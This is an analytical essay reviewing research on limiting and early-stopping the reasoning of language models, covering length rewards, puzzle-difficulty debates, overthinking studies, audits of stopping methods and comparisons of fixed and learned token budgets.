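where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L_{\max}$ is the longest reasoning allowed (6,144 tokens), and $d$ is the preferred direction. It is −1 if the shorter half did better, +1 if the longer half did better and 0 if they tied. Suppose the shorter half contains six right answers and the longer half four. Then $d$ is −1, a right answer of 1,536 tokens scores 0.75, and one of 3,072 tokens scores 0.5.

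Comparing eight answers with eight is noisy. If length made no difference on a question the model solves half the time, the halves would tie only about 20% of the time, and CARE would push the length in a random direction the other 80% of the time. Those pushes should roughly cancel out across questions. Ties are much more common on questions the model nearly always or almost never solves, so the method mostly doesn't change the length on those.

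These are average accuracies on four sets of competition mathematics, with average tokens in brackets:

| Model | Untouched | GRPO, correctness only | DAST | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% (11,586) | 41.2% (9,049) | 38.6% (11,938) | 43.8% (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% (11,078) | 54.8% (7,767) | 44.1% (11,811) | 57.4% (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% (11,200) | 58.6% (8,371) | 57.0% (9,350) | 59.6% (7,707) |

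Most of the shortening came from ordinary GRPO, which has no length-based reward. The cap of 6,144 tokens during training probably explains this, since a trace that exceeded it had little chance of earning a reward. CARE added one to three points of accuracy and shortened the traces by a further 8% to 11%. DAST, which gives longer budgets to questions the model often fails, did worse than the unmodified model in two of the three cases, though its creators reported much better results with their own setup.

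He and colleagues also trained models with a bonus for longer traces on every question. The traces grew, but late in training more and more of the extra tokens repeated the same steps. This adds to the doubt about DR. SAF's bonus, although that one applies only to long attempts at nearly hopeless questions. With a penalty for length, Qwen3-4B's traces became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because wrong answers got longer.

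### Three regimes in a set of puzzles

The idea that reasoning helps most on questions of middling difficulty goes back at least to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely debated paper from Apple. It used four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

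"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models did as well or better without reasoning. On medium ones, reasoning gave a clear advantage. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left.

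*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test mistook a limit on output for an inability to reason. The models had to list every move, at roughly ten tokens each. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, but the models could output at most 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they mostly succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

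Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed the largest Hanoi puzzles and the unsolvable crossings. They pointed out, though, that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, about 2,500 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the token limit, and suggests that models cut long answers short even when they have tokens left. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens, and treats the token limit as a minor factor in that range.

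I think the objection is right about the largest puzzles but wrong about the medium-sized ones. The exact sizes matter little now because they describe models from early 2025, but it is still useful to know that a model can seem incapable because its output is limited. Questions counted as "never solved" are unsolved only at the limits somebody has tried, and a few may be solvable with more tokens.

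### A hundred questions

An invented example shows where the costs and savings fall. Suppose a model faces 100 questions:

- It solves 40 easy ones, writing 2,000 tokens on each when 500 would be enough.
- It solves 40 middling ones, writing 6,000 tokens on each. Thirty of them need 2,500 tokens and ten need 4,500.
- It never solves the other 20, and writes 16,000 tokens on each.

The table compares no limit, a limit of 4,000 tokens, and a hindsight oracle that uses only the tokens each question needs and none on questions the model can't solve.

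| Questions | No limit | 4,000-token limit | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 80,000 tokens, 40 right | 80,000 tokens, 40 right | 20,000 tokens, 40 right |
| 40 middling | 240,000 tokens, 40 right | 160,000 tokens, 30 right | 120,000 tokens, 40 right |
| 20 never solved | 320,000 tokens, 0 right | 80,000 tokens, 0 right | 0 tokens, 0 right |
| Total | 640,000 tokens, 80 right | 320,000 tokens, 70 right | 140,000 tokens, 80 right |

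Without a limit, the model uses half its tokens on 20 questions it never solves. The limit halves total token use, and three quarters of that saving comes from those questions. It saves nothing on the easy questions, because their traces are already shorter than 4,000 tokens, even though three quarters of each one is unnecessary. The limit harms only the ten middling questions that need 4,500 tokens.

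#### A fixed limit

Here 4,000 tokens is a poor choice, as the same calculation at other limits shows:

| Limit | Total tokens | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 40 |
| 2,500 | 230,000 | 70 |
| 4,000 | 320,000 | 70 |
| 4,500 | 350,000 | 80 |
| None | 640,000 | 80 |

Raising the limit from 4,000 to 4,500 uses 30,000 more tokens and gains ten answers. Lowering it from 4,000 to 2,500 uses 90,000 fewer tokens and loses no further answers. Real questions don't fall into such neat groups, so real curves are smoother.

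Limits chosen from measured curves can lower costs with little change in accuracy. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tuned limits for seven reasoning models on five sets of science, medical and general questions, with a separate fast model writing the answer from the truncated reasoning. The limits cut costs by 39% to 80%, and average accuracy on each set changed by at most about one point in either direction.

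The same paper broke down a single limit of 1,500 tokens by difficulty on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions with official difficulty ratings:

| Official rating | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, 1,500-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| Middle | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Hard | 61.0% | 56.1% |

Almost all of the loss was on questions rated hard. The models got 61% of those questions right with full traces, so many were probably middling for these models, which would resolve the apparent conflict with the example. The breakdown was added after the main results, so the exact sizes of the losses deserve some caution.

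#### A classifier

A perfect classifier based on the model's own record would give 500 tokens to each easy question, 4,500 to each middling one and none to the rest. It would use 200,000 tokens in total and get 80 answers right. That is still 60,000 more tokens than the oracle would use, because a single budget for all the middling questions has to be large enough for the ten that need the most.

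The limit set for each kind of question matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier sorted the questions perfectly but let the hardest ones run without a limit, as the HRBench judge does, the model would use 520,000 tokens. DiffAdapt's lower limit for the hardest questions would avoid most of that waste, but applying it to middling questions that need the full length would lose correct answers.

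Labelling a middling question easy loses a right answer, while labelling a never-solved question middling wastes 4,500 tokens, or 18 cents at the Fable price. An operator who cares about accuracy should therefore have the classifier choose the longer budget when it is unsure.

#### Early stopping

A perfect early-stopping rule would match the oracle on the 80 questions the model can solve. But the rule waits for an answer to settle, which may never happen on the other 20. If all 20 ran to 16,000 tokens, the total would be 460,000, more than the fixed limit used. If the model instead settled on a wrong answer, the rule would stop there and save tokens without losing accuracy.

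Combining the stopping rule with a fixed limit of 4,500 tokens would reduce the total to 230,000 tokens, with 80 right answers. The limit caps the tokens used on hopeless questions, and the stopping rule shortens the reasoning on easy ones, where a fixed limit saves nothing. Real detectors perform much worse than this, and recognising hopeless questions earlier would require a model that can stop without an answer.

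### When more reasoning loses right answers

The example assumes that a model keeps a right answer once it finds one. If models sometimes abandon right answers, a limit can raise accuracy as well as save tokens.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to track how answers changed with the token budget. They tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and s1, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. From each budget to the next, they recorded which answers changed from wrong to right and which from right to wrong.

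On 60 AIME problems, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, it peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens on AIME, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They read 80 right-to-wrong cases and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it.

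The direction of the result is plausible, but the flip counts can't be right as published. The paper lists 61 right-to-wrong and 43 wrong-to-right flips from 8,000 tokens onwards. On 60 problems, a net loss of 18 answers would have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but the reported accuracy rose by about one point over that range. The decline after the peak on AIME is also less than one problem out of 60, so the later losses are far less certain than the early gains.

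Their results by difficulty are more useful. On MATH-500, the best budget rose from 1,000 tokens for the easiest of the five published levels to 7,500 for the hardest. The levels are human labels, and the averages hide differences within each level, but one limit clearly doesn't suit all five.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for the same effect in four open models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. After excluding answers that the limit cut off, they found that models lost a previously right answer on 3% to 19% of questions. Between 86% and 94% of those questions were affected in only one model, so they conclude that overthinking depends more on the model than on the question.

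I doubt this is overthinking. The models always took the most probable next token, and the limit was a software cutoff, so a model that finished within 512 tokens should write the same text when the cutoff is 1,024. If its answer changed anyway, small variations in how the service ran the model are a likelier cause. Random variations would also affect different questions in different models. The measurement shows how much apparent overthinking can come from noise.

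#### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

*Does Thinking More always Help?* found a much larger decline when it used the word "Wait" to make three small distilled models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keep reasoning. On primary-school problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its natural traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Extending the traces to an average of 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but extending them to about 16,000 lowered it to 70.3%.

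The proposed explanation is that extra reasoning makes the answers more variable. Picture all possible answers on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread $\sigma_\pi$, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve, centred on the right one, with spread $\sigma_r$. If the two centres are a distance $m$ apart and $v = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{e^{-m^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

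Suppose the model's typical answer is 3 units from the right one and $\sigma_r$ is 1. With a spread of 0.5, the model almost always gives the same wrong answer, and the expected reward is 0.010. With a spread of 2.8, it sometimes lands on the right answer, and the reward rises to 0.081. With a spread of 10, its answers are scattered widely, and the reward falls to 0.038. If the typical answer is already right, any extra spread lowers the reward.

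On this account, the early gains come from luck, not better reasoning. The measurements are consistent with that. The smallest model's answers to primary-school problems had an entropy (a measure of how varied they were) of 0.23 with natural traces and 2.79 after forced extensions to about 6,000 tokens. But this shows only that variety and accuracy changed together, and answers to mathematics problems don't really lie on a line where near misses earn partial credit. Repeatedly interrupting a model when it tries to finish might also confuse it and make its answers more variable.

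The same paper suggests spending the tokens on several independent attempts and taking the most common answer. With 16,000 tokens per question, this method scored up to 22 points higher than one trace extended with "Wait". On the primary-school problems, the method scored about 10 points higher than a single natural trace but used roughly forty times as many tokens.

Voting also helps most on middling questions. If a model solves a question 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority of 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time. If it never solves the question, 15 attempts only use more compute. Voting needs answers that software can compare, so it works better for numerical answers than for essays.

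#### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, even when the models chose the length themselves rather than being forced to continue. To test the case where models chose the length, they sampled five answers per question, ranked them by reasoning length and compared the accuracy of each rank. Because the ranking was done within each question, harder questions that draw longer reasoning didn't skew the comparison.

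One task asks a trivial question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but surrounds it with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 scored almost 100% with little reasoning and 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. The scores of OpenAI's o3 were more stable.

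The version with five distractions was a middling task for R1, judged by its success rate, and He and colleagues would expect length to matter on such tasks. People would have labelled it easy, like the rest of these questions.

On another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor, but as it reasoned longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, longer natural traces were less accurate in all three models the paper examines in detail, and the longest traces often contained excessive hypothesis testing and second-guessing.

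Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke the problem. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning grew longer. The results show that limiting reasoning can sometimes improve answers, particularly when a prompt contains a lot of irrelevant material, but they don't show how often ordinary users meet such cases.

### How far this carries over to the strongest models

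Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The general pattern holds for the strongest current models, but the numbers do not. Stronger models also gain little from a larger token budget on routine questions, but on very hard tasks they keep improving with more computation, far beyond the limits suggested by results from small models.

*ReasonLab* (2026) raised the reasoning budget on multiple-choice questions from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy rose by about half a point for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 and by about two points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget on average, so a limit of 8,192 tokens would rarely have affected them.

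*PointerBench* (2026), which tests pointing at the right spot on a computer screen, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5% without reasoning, 77.3% at low effort and 77.7% at medium. Extra effort helps more on harder mixtures of questions. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

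The clearest evidence on very hard tasks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 up to millions of tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. On research-level mathematics, expert-level general questions, computer terminal tasks and cybersecurity, scores kept rising as budgets grew past the usual limits. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, partly because they solved harder tasks.

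Those budgets cover everything the model reads and writes over many steps, including its use of tools, rather than one reasoning trace. In the main experiment, each step still had a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. Under one of the two test conditions, the software told the model whether each submission was right and stopped at the first success, which resembles a hindsight oracle more than ordinary use. So the results don't show that one very long trace would do as well, but they do show that a tight overall limit can keep a strong model from doing much of what it is capable of.

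More reasoning effort doesn't help every strong model equally. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests scientific judgement in models that design their own experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 identified a mechanism missing from the explanation in 35% of attempts at its default effort, 65% at high effort, and 92% and 93% at the top two settings. The lower of those two settings cost half as much as the higher. Several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 32,000 reasoning tokens, showed no detectable improvement in their predictions at their highest setting.

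On this test, a limit chosen for Sonnet 4.5 would have prevented most of Opus 5.5's successes. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse at maximum effort than at its default. However, 60 of its 66 attempts at maximum effort ran out of the test's allowance for input tokens, so the drop may be due to that allowance rather than to overthinking.

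## Can a model tell when it has reasoned enough?

The objection to limits set by people assumes that the model can give a better signal of when it has reasoned enough. Such signals exist, but software that uses them to stop the model tends either to save few tokens or to lose correct answers. A fixed limit tested on sample questions often does about as well.

### Evidence for a signal

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the signal in the probabilities that a model assigns to its own text. (They are not the team behind AdaCtrl.) A model normally writes one trace and picks each token partly at random. In their main test, the software developed four traces at once:

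1. It extends each unfinished trace with its eight most probable next tokens, which makes 32 candidates.
2. It scores each candidate by the average log-probability of all its tokens so far and keeps the best four.
3. When a trace produces the end-of-thinking token, the search stops and the model answers from that trace.

The score of a trace $y$ with $k$ tokens, for question $x$ and model $\pi$, is

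$$\Phi(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose one candidate's tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and another's have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The second candidate scores higher if only the latest token counts, but the first scores higher on the geometric mean of all three, at 0.79 against 0.61.

On 100 questions from MATH-500, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters got 84% right with ordinary sampling and wrote 3,419 tokens per response. With the search that scored whole traces, it got 92% right and wrote 2,609 tokens. Scoring candidates by the latest token alone shortened responses further, to 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. In the whole-trace search, the end-of-thinking token was consistently the top choice by the time it became a candidate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit signal for when to stop, which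 ordinary sampling obscures.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The search compares traces and picks one that was confident throughout, rather than finding the right moment to stop in a given trace. Such traces happen to be shorter and more often right. The search also uses far more computation than it appears to, since four parallel traces of about 2,200 tokens each total about 9,000 tokens. The baseline may be weak too, because its sampling was more random than the model's developers recommend.

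Training removes the need to run the search at answer time. Huang and colleagues replaced two of the eight practice answers per question in reinforcement learning with answers from a version of the search. Afterwards Qwen3-8B, writing a single ordinary trace, scored 95.0% on MATH-500 with 3,015 tokens, against 94.4% with 5,640 before. The same training without the search gave 93.6% with 4,470 tokens, so the search accounts for about half of the saving. On AIME 2025, length fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052 and accuracy from 67.3% to 66.6%. The model could evidently reason sufficiently in shorter traces, although the training also relied on known right answers to reward them.

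### Ten stopping methods on the same traces

Most practical methods monitor a single reasoning trace to determine when to end it. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far, an audit of ten early-stopping methods on five small open models, from Gemma 4 E4B to gpt-oss-20b. The eight question sets covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and factual accuracy.

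Comparing stopping methods is difficult because a model writes a different trace each time. The audit avoids this by replaying stored traces:

1. The model answers each question once in full, and the software stores the trace.
2. The software replays the trace and shows every method the same text up to each checkpoint.
3. When a method decides to stop, the model writes a final answer from that point.
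4. The software adds up all the tokens involved, including reasoning, trial answers, sufficiency checks and the final answer.

For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used a hindsight oracle with twelve budgets from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

#### The efficiency score

Target-Integrated Token Efficiency is a single score between 0 and 1 for how close a method comes to the oracle's token use at many levels of accuracy.

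Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without reasoning and the oracle gets 90%. One target is halfway, at 65%. Starting with the cheapest questions, the oracle might reach 65% by including questions that cost up to 1,000 tokens, while a stopping method has to include some that cost 4,000. The method then scores 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25 at that target. The calculation covers 1,000 targets $q$ between the two accuracies:

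$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{q} \min\left(1, \frac{C_{\text{oracle}}(q)}{C_{\text{method}}(q)}\right)$$

$C(q)$ is the number of tokens needed to reach target $q$. Targets the method never reaches count as zero. In the example, a method that peaks at 75% accuracy would miss the top 30% of the targets and could score at most 0.7.

The highest score in the whole audit was 0.468, for Thought Calibration on programming questions with Gemma. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science:

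| Method | Accuracy | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4% | – |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | – |
| Statistical Early Stopping | 82.4% | 0.191 |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 0.278 |
| DEER | 77.3% | 0.381 |
| EntroCut | 77.3% | 0.380 |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 0.289 |
| DynaSor | 70.9% | 0.286 |
| DTSR (variant) | 70.4% | 0.281 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 0.216 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1% | 0.254 |
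| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 0.089 |
| No reasoning | 38.1% | – |

The oracle beat full reasoning by seven points, while the two most token-efficient methods scored five points below full reasoning. Statistical Early Stopping, which reacts to signs of uncertainty in the trace, matched full reasoning mainly because it cut very little of the trace. No method was best across models and subjects. Nguyen and colleagues also tried stopping by a vote between DEER and EntroCut. On gpt-oss, where one vote was enough to stop, the combination scored 0.337, lower than either method alone.

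The gap to the oracle is partly an artefact, because the oracle gets twelve attempts at each question. The methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because each used the same settings for all five models and the DTSR variant asks for its rating inside the trace, which its developers had found less efficient. TERMINATOR did much better in its developers' tests on other models. The low scores therefore reflect both weak signals and settings that weren't tuned for each model.

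#### Programs and facts

Stopping methods did worse outside mathematics and science. On programming questions, the best efficiency score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. Trial answers are less informative for programs because the first 20 tokens are mostly imports and function declarations, which look much the same whether or not the model has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed 100 tokens for each trial answer and left out the methods that need complete trial programs, which would have taken too much computation.

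On two tests of factual accuracy, some early-stopping methods did worse than no reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% without reasoning and 56.9% with its full traces, but 46.5% with DEER and 45.9% with EntroCut. Both methods also used more tokens than answering without reasoning. Perhaps they stopped the model while it was weighing an objection it would later have dismissed. But DEER raised the distilled DeepSeek model's score on the same tests from 54.0% to 56.5%.

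### Right answers that later reasoning overturns

A stopping rule works best if a model keeps a right answer once it has one. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took every case in which one method stopped at a right answer and checked the answers from methods that stopped later on the same trace. With the distilled DeepSeek model, 20.6% of those later answers were wrong on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up claims, and 17.9% were wrong on programming questions. On MATH-500 and AIME 2026, less than 2% were wrong.

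In one example, gpt-oss-20b first concluded, correctly, that options A and B were both right. It then generated an exception for trade secrets, rejected A and chose only B.

Some reversals are only noise, because a model that answers twice from the same trace can give two different answers. Nguyen and colleagues stopped a sample of traces at random points, had the model write eight answers at each, and fitted to its accuracy the best curve that never falls as reasoning continues. Drops in accuracy exceeded what chance would produce around such a curve by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. So continued reasoning sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, but the average effect is small. In a closer reading of 40 traces, 23 of 56 reversals changed only the answer the model gave when forced to stop, not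 the answer written in the trace.

*Thinking Past the Answer* suggests a larger possible gain from stopping at the right moment. Caldarella and colleagues mainly tested models that reason about images. Stopping each trace at its first right answer raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average, and by up to 21% according to the paper's summary. Lucky guesses probably explain only part of this gain, because models lost right answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where guessing is easier.

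Caldarella and colleagues then tried a rule usable in practice, which stops the model's reasoning when the trial answer has stayed the same for a set number of lines.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average length (lines) | Reached a right answer but ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 lines | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 lines | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

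The rule cut the length by at least half, but it made harmful overthinking more common. Suppose a model has the right answer at line 3, the same wrong one at lines 4 and 5, and the right one again from line 6. A rule that stops after two matching answers in a row would stop at line 5 with the wrong answer, whereas the full trace recovers. Cutting waste and protecting right answers are therefore separate problems, and stopping when trial answers agree helps only with the first.

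### Why agreement between trial answers misleads

Trial answers can agree before the work is finished, as an arithmetic problem shows. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. They made the model give a trial answer at seven points in its 1,060-token trace.

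| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109. The number 99 is Allen's age now, so the model had skipped the last step of the problem. A rule that stops after two matching answers would have ended the reasoning at 128 tokens and returned 99.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* tested whether any version of the agreement rule avoids such mistakes. The researchers took stored traces from Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of competition mathematics and forced trial answers at regular intervals. They tested 3,520 rules, which varied in how many recent answers they compared, how many had to match, how often they checked and how early they could stop the reasoning. Before looking at the results, the researchers fixed three standards,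 each pairing a maximum loss of accuracy with a minimum saving.

| Standard | Maximum loss | Minimum saving | Loss from the best agreement rule at that saving | DEER's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28.2% saved |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.0 point lost, 29.6% saved |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 31.9% saved |

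None of the 3,520 rules met any of the three standards. Only 40 kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. DEER, which decides when to stop from the model's confidence in a trial answer, met all three standards, and did so again on two models the researchers had held back.

How far the rules fell short depends on how the results are averaged. Each combination of model, question set and random seed counted equally, although some contained only six or eight problems. When every problem counted equally instead, still no rule passed, but the best safe rule came close to the required 10% saving.

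#### What the agreeing answers contain

Three further measurements explain why agreement is a poor signal:

- On MATH-500, the distilled model's first run of three matching answers was right 50.5% of the time, and its completed traces were right 90.7% of the time. On one problem it gave the same wrong answer, 37, at ten checks in a row before it reached the right one, 46.
- Two differently worded requests for an answer, made at the same point of the same trace, got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace. Near the end they differed 16% of the time.
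- Two people classified 134 cases in which trial answers agreed on a wrong answer. In 57% the model had not yet settled on anything, in 19% the format of the request had distorted the answer, and in only 25% had the model settled on a wrong value.

An early trial answer is often a placeholder that the model produces because the software forces it to answer. Repeating the request produces the same placeholder. Agreement is more informative when the answers come from separate traces, because a mistake in one may not appear in the others, whereas successive trial answers in a single trace all build on the same text.

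Requiring a longer run of matching answers makes premature stops less common but greatly reduces the token savings. A rule that waited for twelve matching answers saved 32% of tokens, but 10.6% of its stops, 216 in all, returned an answer that the model abandoned later in the full trace. In 155 of those cases, the full trace corrected a wrong answer, and in only 16 did stopping early preserve a right answer that the full trace lost. Waiting for thirty matching answers saved only 8% of tokens, and about 7% of stops were still premature.

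The paper also tested DEER's two advantages separately: its use of confidence and its checks at turning points. Among settings that lost at most one point, agreement saved 0.2% when checked at regular intervals and 3.9% when checked at DEER's turning points. Confidence saved 13.9% at regular intervals and 28.3% at the turning points. Confidence is therefore the better signal, and it works best where the model is about to change direction. These results all come from mathematics problems with short answers that software can check, and the audit gives reason to doubt that DEER's success extends to programs or factual questions.

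### Models that go on reasoning after a forced stop

A model may keep reasoning even after a well-timed stop. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often models wrote a second end-of-thinking token in their answers after software had closed their reasoning early. A second token suggests that the model had carried on reasoning in the space meant for the answer. The table averages results from five sets of mathematics and science questions, and its last two columns are calculated from the average token counts.

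| Model and method | Second end-of-thinking token | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped early | Reasoning tokens saved | Reasoning and answer tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 34% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSor | 23% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 57% | 25% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 14B, DEER | 16% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 22% | 4% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 14B, DynaSor | 28% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 45% | 14% |
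| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, DynaSor | 3% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 64% | 40% |

With DEER, QwQ-32B's reasoning trace became 44% shorter, but its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%. Counting only reasoning tokens would greatly overstate the saving. The effect depends on the model and was mostly absent in Qwen3-14B.

The extra text looks like the reasoning that the early stop removed. In the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, its length correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens removed. It contained words such as "Wait", which were nearly absent after the second end-of-thinking token. On MATH-500, the second token appeared in about 40% of cases when the stop had removed more than nine tenths of the trace, and never when the model had ended the trace itself.

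Koh and colleagues suspected that the model paid too little attention to the inserted token when generating later ones. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier text. When they raised it, the distilled model wrote the token again in 3.8% of its answers instead of 16.3%, and the answers were about half as long, which supports their explanation for that model. With QwQ-32B the share fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%, and they think a habit learned in training is the more likely cause. Simpler remedies worked about as well on the distilled model. Adding a phrase that announces the answer, just before the inserted token, almost eliminated the problem and left accuracy slightly higher.

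Enforcing a clean stop can cut off useful reasoning, though. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where the distilled model had kept reasoning, it lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some of the accuracy reported for early-stopping methods therefore comes from reasoning they failed to stop.

#### Right answers with weaker support

A model can also stop early, answer correctly and leave reasoning that doesn't justify the answer. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate from 10 to 100 how well the remaining trace supported the final answer. Among correct answers, early stopping lowered the rating in 63 of 64 comparisons, which covered four methods, four models and four question sets. With DEER, the rating on GPQA fell by 18.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and 3.6 for Qwen3.5-4B. On TruthfulQA, every method lowered the rating by at least 9.8 points on every model.

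A judge will probably find less support in a shorter trace, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. The loss matters to a teacher who wants to show the method or an engineer who has to check it, but little to a user who wants only the answer. Even among full traces, nearly half of those rated poorly contradicted the final answer.

### A learned rule against a tested fixed budget

Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget under the same limit on mistakes, which is a harder test than a comparison with full reasoning. They count a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after its full trace but gets it wrong after stopping early. If $F$ is 1 when the full trace gives the right answer, and $C$ is 1 when the stopped trace does, the risk to control is

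$$R = \Pr(F = 1,\ C = 0) \le \alpha$$

The main tests set $\alpha$ at 5%. Accuracy can't fall by more than $R$, because every fall comes from lost questions. In the example about Allen's age, a budget of 256 tokens loses the question, but a budget of 512 does not.

Their learned rule checks a trace at up to 14 points. At each one, a small classifier combines eight facts, including the length so far, the model's confidence in its trial answer and how long the answer has stayed the same. Learn then Test, the statistical procedure used in Thought Calibration, certifies the learned rule's threshold and the length of the fixed budget on questions with known answers. Both therefore carry the same guarantee, and the cheaper one wins. The table gives the share of tokens each saved:

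| Questions | Model | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 7B | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of 15 combinations | | 20.5% | 22.7% |

The learned rule beat the fixed budget by 10 to 17 points when Qwen3 models answered free-form mathematics questions. Some of those answers settle much later than others, and a fixed budget has to be long enough for the late ones. On MMLU-Pro the fixed budget did better with all four models, by 4 to 14 points. The models got 18% to 41% of those questions wrong even with full traces, and stopping early on a question the model would get wrong anyway doesn't reduce accuracy. A fixed budget cuts every long trace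 on such questions, while the learned rule often lets the model keep reasoning because no confident answer appears.

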